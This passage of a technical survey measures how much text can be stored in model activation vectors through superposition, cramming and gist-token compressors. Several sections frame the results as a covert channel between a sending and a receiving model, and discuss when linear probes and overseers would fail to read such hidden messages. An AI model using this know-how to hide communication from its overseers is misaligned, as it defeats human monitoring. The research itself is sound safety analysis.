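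The figure of 1,470 bits is calculated as if all sets were equally likely. In ordinary text, features occur together in predictable ways, which lowers the average. A model's feature directions can also reflect these patterns. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions so that each strengthens the other's readout. However, this makes an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" harder to read.

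*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how many features a production model uses. It studied the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and around 12 million of these were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

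Identifying which 300 of 12 million features are active takes at most about 5,000 bits. This is a rough upper estimate because some sets of features are far more likely than others. It doesn't include how strongly each feature is active or whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Templeton and colleagues report that the dictionary's reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the vectors.

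### Superposition in trained networks

Counting dictionary features can overstate superposition, because a larger dictionary may split one feature into several. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) weight each feature by how much the network uses it in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They add up each feature's activation over many samples, divide by the total for all features to get its share, and compute the entropy H of the shares. With H in bits, the number of "effective features" is 2^H. For example, four features with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, as calculated earlier, so they count as about 3.4 effective features.

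They measure superposition by dividing the number of effective features by the number of neurons. They interpret a ratio above 1 as lossy compression, since features then have to share dimensions and interfere.

In 100 toy networks that packed 20 features into 5 neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights. Small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences showed no superposition. They used about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting, and their performance collapsed when Bereska and colleagues compressed them much further. This is probably because these tasks need the same features on nearly every input, so the features aren't rare enough to share dimensions.

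The result was very different for Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one early MLP layer, 21,000 dictionary features were active at some point. Bereska and colleagues give two different figures for the number of effective features, 5,600 and about 10,000, which are about 11 and 20 times the layer's 512 outputs.

These numbers are more useful for comparing networks than as literal counts. They depend on the size and training of the dictionary, as Bereska and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't measure how many bits a vector carries. An effective count of 5,600 corresponds to an entropy of 12.5 bits, but this describes how activation divides among features over many texts. It doesn't show how many features are active at once, which determines how many bits are needed to name them.

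Shi and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the packing degree, which is the number of features per dimension that a single decoder of a specified kind can recover to a specified accuracy. Two rare features on one axis have a packing degree of 2 with a ReLU decoder, but 0 with linear readouts that must explain more than half of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues found no reported packing degree for a trained network.

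### Storing features and computing with them

A receiver usually has to do more than read stored features, and may need to combine them into new ones, such as "mentions a dog and is in French". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, show that computing new features takes many more neurons than storing the same number. When only a few features are active at once, d neurons can store exponentially many features, but for broad families of tasks, a network with d neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new ones.

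The argument counts the information in the weights. Suppose a network has to output, in a specified order, whether both features are active in each of N pairs. The pairs have N! possible orders, and each requires different behaviour, so the weights must encode which order applies. That takes about N log₂ N bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of d neurons each has on the order of d² weights. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits, N log₂ N can't exceed a constant times d², so N is at most on the order of d²/log₂ d. For a width of 4,096, that is about 1.4 million, again with the constant omitted.

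Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, using on the order of √N·log N neurons when at most two input features are active. Both results concern an architecture that must perform any task in the family, given the right weights. A network built for a single task may need fewer neurons.

Shi and colleagues describe one such design by Hänni and colleagues, which computes the AND of every pair of input features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. A readout detects whether both inputs in a particular pair are active by averaging the neurons connected to both. If each of the n inputs has its own entry in the input vector, the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of log n. But for a million inputs, the eighth power of log₂ n is about 25 billion, so the formula doesn't indicate how large a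 practical network would be.

A vector could thus contain more features than the layers reading it can process. Garg and colleagues note that a following layer can take only as many weighted sums of the vector as it has neurons. A sender may therefore be able to put more information into the vector than a particular receiver can act on.

### Probes that fail

Overseers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. If the probe fails, the feature may still be present in a form the probe can't read. In the example of two features on one axis, a linear probe that estimates a feature's strength never gets above an R² of 1/2, while a ReLU decoder recovers that strength almost perfectly.

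Models may have better decoders than a linear probe. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative methods of sparse decoding, and concludes that language models could pack features too densely for linear probes or standard sparse autoencoders to read. Vompa does not show that any trained model does this. Still, the favourable k log n result covers only combinations picked independently of the directions, so an overseer cannot rely on it if training has selected combinations because a linear probe misreads them.

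Shi and colleagues conclude that even a successful probe does not establish that the model uses what the probe found. Hänni and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of input features from suitable random networks with no training. Showing that the model uses a feature requires changing that feature inside the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

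## Text stored in one vector by direct optimization

Kuratov and colleagues searched for vectors that make a model reproduce a chosen text, a technique now called cramming. They used 14 open models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B.

Cramming trains a separate vector for each text while the model's weights stay fixed. The vector is as wide as a token embedding, starts as random numbers, and goes in front of the text, where a first token would normally be. The model predicts each token of the text from the vector and the tokens before it, and the cross-entropy measures how far off the predictions are. The software then uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each entry of the vector would affect the cross-entropy, and moves every entry slightly in the direction that lowers it. Kuratov and colleagues repeated this up to 5,000 times for each text, stopping early if the model's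 top prediction was right at every position.

The experiments used three measures. Decoding capacity is the length of the longest text for which the model's top prediction is right for more than 99% of the tokens. Token gain is how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it. If a model correctly predicts 990 of 1,000 tokens with the vector and 300 without, the token gain is 690. Information gain is the fall in total cross-entropy described earlier.

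### How much text fits

Kuratov and colleagues used books from Project Gutenberg, fan fiction published after October 2024, and lists of words drawn at random from the 100,000 most common in a standard vocabulary. The table gives their results for five models. Pythia is an older family of open models, and Mamba is an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention.

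| Model | Width | Books: tokens | Books: bits gained | Random words: tokens | Random words: bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 1,600 | 288 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The book lengths come from a fixed list that jumps from 1,568 to 2,048 tokens, so the limit for Llama-3.1-8B could be somewhat higher than 1,568. Its average token gain on books was only 1,094 because the model can predict many of the tokens without the vector.

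Memorization doesn't explain these results. The fan fiction was too recent to be in any model's training data, yet each model that Kuratov and colleagues tested on it did about as well as on the books. Width doesn't explain them either, because the three models in the table with a width of 2,048 gained between 793 and 2,120 bits on books, and Pythia-2.8B, which is wider, reached only 128 tokens.

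The number of bits gained is a better guide to what fits than the number of tokens. If a text's cross-entropy without the vector is below a threshold that depends on the model, the search finds a vector that reproduces the text. Above that threshold, the vector removes a roughly constant number of bits. For a model with a threshold of 4,900 bits, a text of 3,000 bits fits completely, while a text of 6,000 bits still has about 1,100 bits of uncertainty after the search. The relationship is nearly the same for books and random words, but a book takes more tokens to reach the threshold because each token is easier to predict.

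Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector, compared with 512 from a single one. Pythia-160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which nearly filled the longest input it accepts. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors would let Llama-3.1-8B reproduce *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens.

### Bits per entry

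On books, Llama-3.1-8B gained 4,866 bits from a vector of 4,096 entries, or about 1.2 bits per entry. That is 7.4% of the 16 bits each entry can hold. On random words, it gained 1.1 bits per entry, or 6.9%. These per-entry figures are calculated from averages that Kuratov and colleagues report, and they vary a lot between models. On books, Llama-3.2-1B reaches 1.0 bits per entry and Pythia-1.4B only 0.4.

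The percentages assume that the search stored each entry in 16 bits. Kuratov and colleagues describe the result as a bfloat16 vector when they compare it with compressed files, but their list of training settings doesn't include the precision. If the search used 32-bit numbers, the ceiling would be 131,072 bits and the share for books would be 3.7%. The yield would still be 1.2 bits per entry.

Kuratov and colleagues calculate utilization differently, dividing the token gain by the maximum number of arbitrary tokens the vector could hold. This gives 28% for Llama-3.1-8B on books. The figure is higher because it counts each token gained as a full 17 bits, although the vector supplied only about 4.4 bits for each.

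The vector stores text less compactly than an ordinary file does. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that the 1,568 tokens, saved as plain text, take up only about 0.8 times as many bits as the vector. A file compressor that used Llama-3.1-8B's predictions could store a text with a cross-entropy of 4,900 bits in a file of about 4,900 bits. The vector takes 65,536 bits to store the same text, but unlike a compressed file, it has to work as an input to the model.

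Random words give the cleanest estimate of what the vector itself contributes, because the model can't use plot, grammar or familiar phrases to fill in gaps. Each word is one of 100,000, so identifying it takes 16.6 bits if all are equally likely. The estimate still isn't perfect. Kuratov and colleagues point out that many words are split into several tokens, and the first token makes the others easier to guess, so 792 tokens of random words carry less information than 792 random tokens.

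Information gain can also overstate what the vector contains. A model that assigns high probability to ordinary prose predicts a list of random words poorly. A few bits indicating that the text is a random list would improve its predictions for the whole text, and the measure would count all of that improvement as information in the vector. This may be why the Pythia models appear to gain more bits from random words than from books. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two figures are within 7% of each other, so a yield a little above 1 bit per entry seems about right for this model and search.

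### When 99% accuracy isn't enough

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token given all the correct tokens before it. A receiver that has only the vector must instead predict each token from those it has already generated, including any errors. At 99% accuracy, a 1,568-token text can contain up to 15 errors, and the effect of each depends on where it occurs.

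Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the errors cluster at the beginning. They took vectors that gave Llama-3.1-8B an average accuracy of 99.1% under teacher forcing and let the model generate the text on its own, always choosing the most probable token. The model got only 0.4% of the tokens right. The first token was wrong for all 50 texts, and the model continued from that error. Giving the first two tokens three times as much weight in the search mostly moved the errors to the second token, which was wrong for 96% of the texts, while the first was wrong for 28%.

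How much of the text the model generates correctly depends heavily on how close the search gets to perfect accuracy. In another set of runs at 1,568 tokens, accuracy under teacher forcing averaged 99.96%, but the model generated only 40% of the tokens correctly. The standard deviation of generation accuracy was 49 percentage points, which suggests that the model reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all.

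Tarasov and colleagues therefore changed the procedure so that it accepts no errors. Their version, progressive cramming, first finds a vector that produces the first token of the text. It then adds the remaining tokens one at a time, each time continuing the search from the vector it already has. It stops when it can't reach 100% accuracy within 1,000 steps for a new token or 10,000 steps for the whole text. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average of 1,438 tokens over 50 book excerpts, with a standard deviation of 380, and an information gain of 4,391 bits. The original result therefore mostly holds under the stricter test, although a run on ten excerpts averaged only 1,064 tokens.

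Even 100% accuracy under teacher forcing doesn't guarantee that the model will generate the text. *Progressive Cramming* lists perfect generation in its main results, but an appendix reports that ordinary generation from these vectors recovers only 68.5% of the tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. The cause is the rounding effect described earlier, in which adding the same numbers in a different order changes the result. The model processes the whole text at once during the search, but during generation it processes a sequence that grows by one token at a time, and the attention software groups its sums differently for different lengths. The search stops as soon as the right token scores barely higher than the runner-up, so a change in the last digits can reverse their order, and every token after that may be wrong.

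Tarasov and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to generate with the same sequence length as the search, which restored most of the lost tokens. The other is to require the model to score the right token above all others by a set margin, which reduces capacity. With a margin of 2, generation was 97% correct, but the average length fell to 1,251 tokens. Perfect generation required extra weight on the tokens with the smallest margins, and the average fell to 700 tokens even with a margin of 1. A sender that can't control the receiver's arithmetic would have to accept something like 700 tokens.

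### The receiver and the search set the limit

All these numbers measure what one receiver can decode from the vectors that one search procedure finds. They aren't upper limits on what a vector can carry, and a better search has already produced higher numbers.

Tarasov and colleagues rewrote the vector as e = Wz + b, where z has, for example, 256 entries, and W and b convert it to full width. For each text, the search adjusts W, z and b together. The model still receives one vector of the usual width, so only the way the search finds that vector changes. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, the average length of text stored rose from 335 tokens to 957, and the information gain rose from 1,208 bits to 3,271. That is 1.6 bits for each of the vector's 2,048 entries, more per entry than Llama-3.1-8B achieved in the original experiments. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 1,438 tokens to 1,697.

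How much text a vector can store also depends on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly to compensate, and repeated the experiment. With Llama-3.1-8B, a vector stored 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, it stored 119 tokens with one layer and 774 with all 36. The smaller Qwen3-4B stored less at every depth. Tarasov and colleagues suggest that the code is stored across the model's width and decoded by its successive layers.

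Capacity did not always rise with depth and size, although they describe the increase as steady. SmolLM2-1.7B stored 455 tokens with eight layers but only 335 with all 24. With two or four layers, it also stored more than the much larger Qwen3-8B. The extra training that repaired the shortened models may have contributed to this, since the full models didn't receive it. A separate comparison within the SmolLM2 family held the depth at eight layers and varied the width. Capacity rose from 42 tokens at a width of 576 to 429 at a width of 2,048, growing much faster than the number of entries in the vector.

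Showing the model the preceding text barely increases how much it can reproduce from the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues gave SmolLM2-1.7B up to 1,024 tokens of that text, it still reproduced only about 360 tokens from the vector. Access to more layers helps much more. With trained vectors at every layer instead of only at the input, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 4,096 tokens, about ten times as many as with progressive cramming, and Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 8,192, the most that fit in the computer's memory. A system that lets a sender write to the whole key-value cache therefore offers a much larger channel than one that accepts a single input vector.

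### Many vectors for the same text

Kuratov and colleagues ran the search repeatedly on the same text from different random starting points. The resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different texts.

Tarasov and colleagues started each optimization from the same vector and changed only the step size. The successful vectors had nearly the same information gain, but were farther from one another than from their starting point. The directions from the starting point to these vectors were nearly perpendicular. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

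This redundancy helps explain why the vector carries only 4,900 bits of text when its format ceiling is 65,536. Reaching the ceiling would require every bit pattern to stand for a different message. If 2^s patterns all produce the same text, s of the vector's bits don't help to distinguish texts. The scattered solutions suggest that the yield is low partly because the receiver treats an enormous number of patterns as equivalent. Many other patterns presumably produce nothing useful.

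If successful vectors all lay in one small region, a sender could learn the region once and search only there. Tarasov and colleagues tested a version of this idea on SmolLM2-1.7B. They made 50 texts share the same W and b, so that only the 256 numbers in z differed between texts. This worked well, storing an average of 742 tokens per text. But when they kept the same W and b and searched for z on 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7 tokens and 36 bits. The shared W and b had adapted to the first 50 texts and were of little use for others.

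### Decoding a text in one forward pass

In the experiments so far, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the vector doesn't have to encode how much of the text the model has already written. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this feedback. Their input consists only of one trained vector, e, followed by as many copies of a second trained vector, m, as needed to reach the length of the text. The model processes them all in one forward pass and predicts one token of the text at each position.

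Llama-3.1-8B produced 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words this way, both with at least 99% accuracy. The method needs two different vectors. When every position contained the same vector, Llama-3.2-1B couldn't reliably produce even two tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that one of the vectors may be mostly structural. Models tend to attend heavily to the first position whatever it contains, and may need a distinctive vector there to process the rest.

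Several texts can share one of the two vectors, and it doesn't matter much which. When 256 texts shared either vector, the best of ten attempts still reproduced 256 tokens almost perfectly. But sharing makes the search less reliable, and in the main tests Llama-3.1-8B reproduced only 362 tokens of natural text when m was shared.

According to Mezentsev and Oseledets, a model can recover roughly twice as much information from the vectors when it writes natural text one token at a time as when it produces all the tokens in one pass. For random words, the two methods perform about equally. The one-pass method produces 279 times as many tokens per second on average. So a receiver can decode a message without writing it out one token at a time, because a single pass through its layers can turn two vectors into hundreds of tokens.

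These solutions are less scattered than the ones Kuratov and colleagues found. Vectors for the same text are almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. The straight line between two vectors for the same text still passes through vectors that don't reproduce it, but Mezentsev and Oseledets could connect the two with a curve that kept the text intact and was at most 1.2 times as long as the line. They see this as a reason to hope that an encoder could learn to produce such vectors directly.

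### Small changes to the vector

Vectors optimized to store text are fragile, and more so as the text gets longer. Tarasov and colleagues mapped a two-dimensional slice of the space around the search path and measured how much of it gave an accuracy above 90%. This area shrank by a factor of about 100 from the start of the search to the end, in models with 135 million to 8 billion weights.

They also tried to simplify the vectors for Llama-3.1-8B. About 83 directions account for 99% of the variation along a typical search path, but a vector rebuilt from that many directions doesn't reproduce the text accurately. The remaining 1% contains details needed to reproduce the text, and the errors again tend to appear at the first token.

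Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, added noise to the vector e in the one-pass method, using Llama-3.2-1B. The noise ranged from 5% to 100% of the vector's length. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and the shape of the noise made little difference.

These results don't rule out a robust code. The searches ran without noise, so they didn't select for vectors that tolerate it. The experiments with margins show that a search can find more robust vectors when robustness is required, but those vectors store less text.

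### Does the vector contain the text or steer the model?

Kuratov and colleagues describe the crammed vector as an episodic memory that stores whatever is specific to one text. Tarasov and colleagues disagree. They attribute the high capacity to "the ease of steering the model through its attention mechanisms" and consider it weak evidence of how densely a vector can represent meaning.

Their main evidence comes from HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage. They stored each passage in a vector and placed the vector before the passage's ordinary text, so the model could still read everything it needed. If the vector represented the passage the way the model normally does, adding it should have done no harm. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The 40.8% figure covers only the passages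 that their vectors reproduced perfectly, about 98% of them, so failed storage doesn't explain the drop.

The damage was greater when the model had to write its answers. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.2% normally and 62.7% with a random vector in front. With a vector that stored both the question and the worked examples before it, the model gave no valid answers. Something about the optimized vector therefore causes the collapse, since an unfamiliar input alone does not.

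To find out where this happens, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector at selected layers. Blocking it in the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. The same early interactions therefore deliver the text and lower the accuracy. Attention to the vector was strongest in the late layers, yet blocking it in any one of them changed very little.

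In another experiment, Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the trained layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random weights, keeping only its embeddings and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. They could still find vectors that made it produce 148 tokens of a book on average, compared with 335 for the intact model. Random layers contain no information about language, so in this case the search must be using the network as an arbitrary function from numbers to tokens.

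Other findings fit the idea of stored content better. The search tends to need more steps for tokens that add more information, meaning those to which the model assigns lower probability. The rank correlation between this information, called surprisal, and the number of steps was 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it was positive for every text. Mezentsev and Oseledets also found that the vectors for two texts were closer together if the texts had been continuations of the same passage, even after controlling for the texts' similarity. The vectors therefore seem to contain some information about the context, although the search optimized only for the right tokens.

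The two descriptions are partly compatible. Picking out one of 2^4,500 texts takes 4,500 bits whether we call it memory or steering. Tarasov and colleagues' objection is about what the receiver can do with those bits. The receiver can recite the text, but there is little sign that it can use the text without reciting it first.

If a receiving model has to write out a hidden message before it can act on it, an overseer has a chance to read the message too. The one-pass method doesn't remove this limitation, because it tests only the top layer's predictions and doesn't show that the model could reason about the text internally.

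Vectors that are both exact and usable may exist, but so far the two goals have proved hard to combine. Bondarenko and colleagues tried to pull the vector e towards a standard embedding of the text's meaning. A weak pull left e almost unrelated to the embedding, and a strong one badly damaged reconstruction. Requiring only that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors worked better, and the model could still reproduce the texts accurately.

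Tarasov and colleagues had some success by keeping the model's internal activations close to their normal values during the search. They stored 32-token passages in SmolLM2-1.7B, let the model keep writing after it recited each passage, and had another language model judge the continuations. The judge rated 12 of 16 as relevant, compared with 10 of 16 without this constraint. With so few examples, the difference may be due to chance, but even 10 of 16 suggests that the vector or the recited passage gave the model information it could use to continue the text.

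### What a sender would need

Cramming proves that an unmodified model can decode thousands of bits from some vectors, but not that a model could write such a vector in the course of its normal work. Kuratov and colleagues used up to 5,000 optimization steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the receiver over the whole text. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, so a full 5,000-step search takes about as much computation as having the receiver read the text 15,000 times. For the larger models and longer texts, the search took 10 to 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre chip. Progressive cramming took up to a day.

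A sending model computes its vector in a single forward pass and can't test the result on the receiver and correct it. A trained encoder would replace the search for each text with learned weights, but existing trained encoders fall far short of crammed vectors in lossless compression. One reason may be that the search has to solve a largely new problem for each text, as the failure of the shared W and b on new texts suggests.

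The sender would also need a way to deliver the vector. A model that accepts only text takes its input vectors from its embedding table, so a text prompt can't insert an arbitrary one. Systems that feed hidden states back into a model, or pass them from one model to another, do provide a way.

An AI agent that can run code could run the search as a program, provided it had the receiver's weights and a suitable chip. Unlike writing a message during a forward pass, this would leave evidence for an overseer, namely the program and several minutes of heavy computation.

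## Gist tokens and other trained context compressors

A trained compressor is a model trained on many texts to turn a new text into a short list of vectors in a single forward pass, without the search that cramming requires. Engineers build compressors to save memory and time, because the key-value cache grows with every token a model reads. Compressors also provide the best available measurements of how much a model can learn to write into vectors in one pass.

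### How gist tokens work

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, wanted to shorten instructions that a model processes repeatedly, such as the standing instructions at the start of every ChatGPT conversation. Each of their training examples has an instruction ("Translate this to French"), an input ("The cat") and an answer ("Le chat"). They added a gist token to the vocabulary and placed one or more copies between the instruction and the input. They then changed the attention mask, which determines which earlier positions each token can attend to. The gist tokens can attend to the instruction, but the input and answer tokens can attend only to the gist tokens and what comes after them.

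The model is trained in the usual way, to give the correct answer a high probability. Since the instruction can now affect the answer only through the gist tokens, training changes the weights so that these tokens hold what the answer depends on. The objective doesn't reward storing the instruction word for word. The training data contained about 105,000 different instructions, so the model had to learn a general way of compressing them.

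Gist tokens compress prompts by up to 26 times. In the hardest test, a single gist token replaced each of 252 hand-written instructions, and the figure is their average length in tokens. The experiments didn't look for the longest instruction that one gist token could replace.

Mu and colleagues compared the gist model with three controls. The positive control had a gist token but an ordinary attention mask, so it could still read the instruction. The negative control never saw the instruction. The third control saw one keyword from it, so that "Write a letter to your boss asking for an increase in salary" became "salary". ChatGPT judged each model's answers against those of the positive control, with 50% meaning equal quality. On the hand-written instructions, the gist model based on LLaMA-7B scored 45.8%, compared with 24.6% for the keyword control and 22.2% for the negative control. Human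 judges rated a sample of 100 and gave the same gist model 52.3%. They gave a second gist model, based on FLAN-T5-XXL, 40.6%.

These scores show that the gist token preserved most of what mattered for the answer, but not that it preserved the instruction. On the hand-written set, the gist model's output was identical to the positive control's only about 10% of the time. In one failure, the instruction listed news categories to choose from, and the model answered "Culture" where the list had "Arts & Culture".

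### How many numbers one gist token holds

A gist token takes up one position in the text but supplies many vectors, because later tokens read its keys and values at every layer. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, and the key and value at each layer contain 4,096 numbers apiece, so a single gist token leaves 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers in the cache. That is 64 times as many as in a single activation vector, and about 4.2 million bits at 16 bits per number.

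Not all of these numbers are independent. The model computes a layer's key and value from the same vector of 4,096 numbers, so together they can't contain more information than that vector does. The first layer's key and value don't depend on the wording of the instruction, because the model computes them from the gist token's fixed embedding before any attention. That leaves at most 31 vectors, or 126,976 numbers.

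Even so, a gist token has far more room than the task needs. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 26 arbitrary tokens carry about 390 bits, and a real instruction carries much less. Mu and colleagues also found that models with one gist token did about as well as models with two, five or ten. We therefore can't infer much from the 26-fold figure about how much a gist token could hold.

### Compressors that pass on one vector per slot

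Other designs pass on only a single vector from each special token. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) introduced the AutoCompressor, which splits a long document into segments of up to 2,048 tokens and adds 50 special tokens after each one. The model's top-layer outputs at those positions become 50 "summary vectors", or about one for every 40 tokens. The model receives these vectors as extra inputs in front of all later segments. It is trained to predict those segments, so the vectors only need to hold information that helps with that.

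Chevalier and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average cross-entropy in bits. With no earlier text, their Llama-2-7B model had a perplexity of 5.40 on the last 2,048 tokens of a document. With 150 summary vectors, its perplexity fell to 5.07, while a comparison model that read the previous 6,144 tokens in full reached 4.76. Over the 2,048 tokens, the summary vectors saved about 190 bits and the full text saved about 370. The vectors may hold more than that, since the test counts only information that helped predict the text that followed.

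*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder trained to compress text into vectors from which the text itself can be recovered. The encoder is a Llama model with about 1% extra trainable weights. It reads the text followed by 128 memory tokens, and its output vectors at those positions, called memory slots, go to an unmodified copy of Llama. Pretraining taught the encoder to produce slots from which that copy could reproduce the original text and also continue it. Later training taught the encoder to produce slots that the copy could use to answer questions.

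With 512 tokens in 128 slots, a fourfold compression, the reconstruction was nearly perfect, scoring 99.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Texts of up to about 300 tokens came back almost without error. At 500 tokens, the model typically made its first mistake around 60% of the way through. Some errors were paraphrases, such as "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove". With 64 or 32 slots the reconstruction got much worse, and Ge and colleagues concluded that compressing more than fourfold is "rather challenging".

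The same encoder failed completely on random tokens, with a BLEU score of 0.2. It also failed, with a score of 3.5, on text scrambled by replacing each token with the next one in the vocabulary list, even though a simple rule would have restored the original. So the encoder had learned to compress ordinary language, and it relied on the decoder to fill in the predictable parts.

### Compressors that pass on keys and values

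*500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) kept the autoencoder's arrangement but passed on the memory tokens' keys and values at every layer. In the Llama 3 model they used, these keys and values total 65,536 numbers per token, 16 times as many as in one vector. They compressed passages of 96 to 480 tokens into 16, 4 or 1 tokens. The test passages were abstracts of scientific papers from after January 2024, too recent for Llama to have memorized.

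Their method reproduced the text better than the in-context autoencoder at every ratio, by 12 to 19 points on a 100-point measure of overlap. In question answering, its advantage was largest when the whole passage was compressed into a single token. But the reproduced text was far from exact. Even when the method compressed 96 tokens into 4, it changed "Kato complexes" in a mathematics abstract to "Kato modules". Across the benchmarks, the model kept 62% to 73% of the performance it had with the full text. Compressing a text 480 times therefore shortens it by that factor but loses much of its content.

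*Long Context Compression with Activation Beacon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also keeps keys and values, and spreads its special tokens, called beacons, through the text. At eightfold compression, one beacon follows every eight tokens. After processing a chunk, the model discards the ordinary tokens' keys and values and keeps the beacons'. Training varied the compression ratio at random between 2 and 32, so a user can choose the ratio after training.

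Zhang and colleagues hid three facts in a 32,000-token context and asked the model for one of them. At eightfold compression, Activation Beacon scored 9.75 out of 10, the same as an uncompressed model, while the in-context autoencoder scored 2.15 and the AutoCompressor 1.60. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the narrowness of single vectors, which they call the main bottleneck for complex information. But Cramming can fit 1,568 tokens into one optimized vector, and an AutoCompressor vector has to cover only 40, so it is hard to accept that capacity is the limit.

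Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs*, placed gist tokens at the end of each sentence instead of at fixed intervals. They trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model only to predict the next token. On a test of exact recall, the uncompressed model scored 100, while the compressed one scored 1 with one gist token per sentence, 30 with two, 90 with four and 95 with eight. Using four per sentence shortened long contexts about sixfold. The method depends on punctuation. In one benchmark, adding a full stop after each label nearly doubled the score, because without it the model compressed the label together with the next question.

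*Context Cascade Compression* (Liu and Qiu, 2025) reports the most accurate reconstruction at high ratios. A 1.5-billion-weight encoder compresses text into 32, 64 or 100 vectors, and a 3-billion-weight decoder learns to reproduce the text from them. Liu and Qiu trained the pair on a million pages of documents. With about 1,250 tokens in 64 vectors (a ratio of 19.7), precision was 98.4%. With 32 vectors (a ratio of 39.4), it was 93.3%. Errors were more common towards the end of the text. The system could also reproduce a passage of disordered English, though at a ratio of only 6.

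| Design | What each special token passes on | Text tokens per special token | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist tokens | Keys and values at all layers | 26 on average in the hardest test | Quality of answers; verbatim details can be lost |
| AutoCompressor | One vector | About 40 | About half the benefit for predicting later text |
| In-context autoencoder | One vector | 4 | Nearly exact text, if it is ordinary language |
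| 500xCompressor | Keys and values at all layers | 6 to 480 | Approximate text; 62–73% of task performance |
| Activation Beacon | Keys and values at all layers | 2 to 32 | Task performance close to uncompressed at 8 |
| Sentence-anchored gists | Keys and values at all layers | About 6 with four per sentence | 90% recall at that setting |
| Context Cascade Compression | One vector | 20 to 39 | 98% to 93% of the text |

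Researchers now use the original gist tokens mainly as a starting point. Mu and colleagues used a fixed number of them, so the compression ratio depended on the length of the prompt. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) fixes the ratio and proposes a replacement called GistPool. *UniGist* (2025) starts from gist tokens spread through the text, an arrangement that Activation Beacon also uses and that earlier work had found most effective. *FlexComp* (2026) trains one model to compress at any of several ratios, up to 510 tokens per memory token. *GistRank* (2026) uses gist-style tokens to represent passages for a model to rank.

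### What compressed contexts lose

The most detailed study of failures is *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained several kinds of gist compressor on the same data, using Llama-3.1-8B, and compared them with the uncompressed model. At fourfold compression, the best design scored 60.6 on questions about retrieved documents, against 61.8 for the uncompressed model. On synthetic recall, which asks for exact items planted in a long context, the score fell from 93.9 without compression to 40.6 at fourfold compression and 11.9 at 32-fold.

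Compression impaired the recall of long exact strings most. Deng and colleagues asked models to reproduce 32-digit identifiers. An uncompressed model that finds the start of the string copies the rest reliably, but compressed models' accuracy over all 32 digits was less than half their accuracy over the first four. The string is spread over several gist tokens, and the model can fail to continue it correctly when moving from one token to the next.

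Surprising details were also more likely to be lost. Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence about someone's special food or special number into a document, where that person was the document's own subject in half of the tests and a "Mr. Tree" in the other half. At eightfold compression, the model recalled the food 50.7% of the time when it belonged to the subject and 35.8% when it belonged to Mr. Tree. For numbers, it was 69.2% and 59.0%. At fourfold compression there was almost no difference, so compression seems to lose unexpected details first when space is short.

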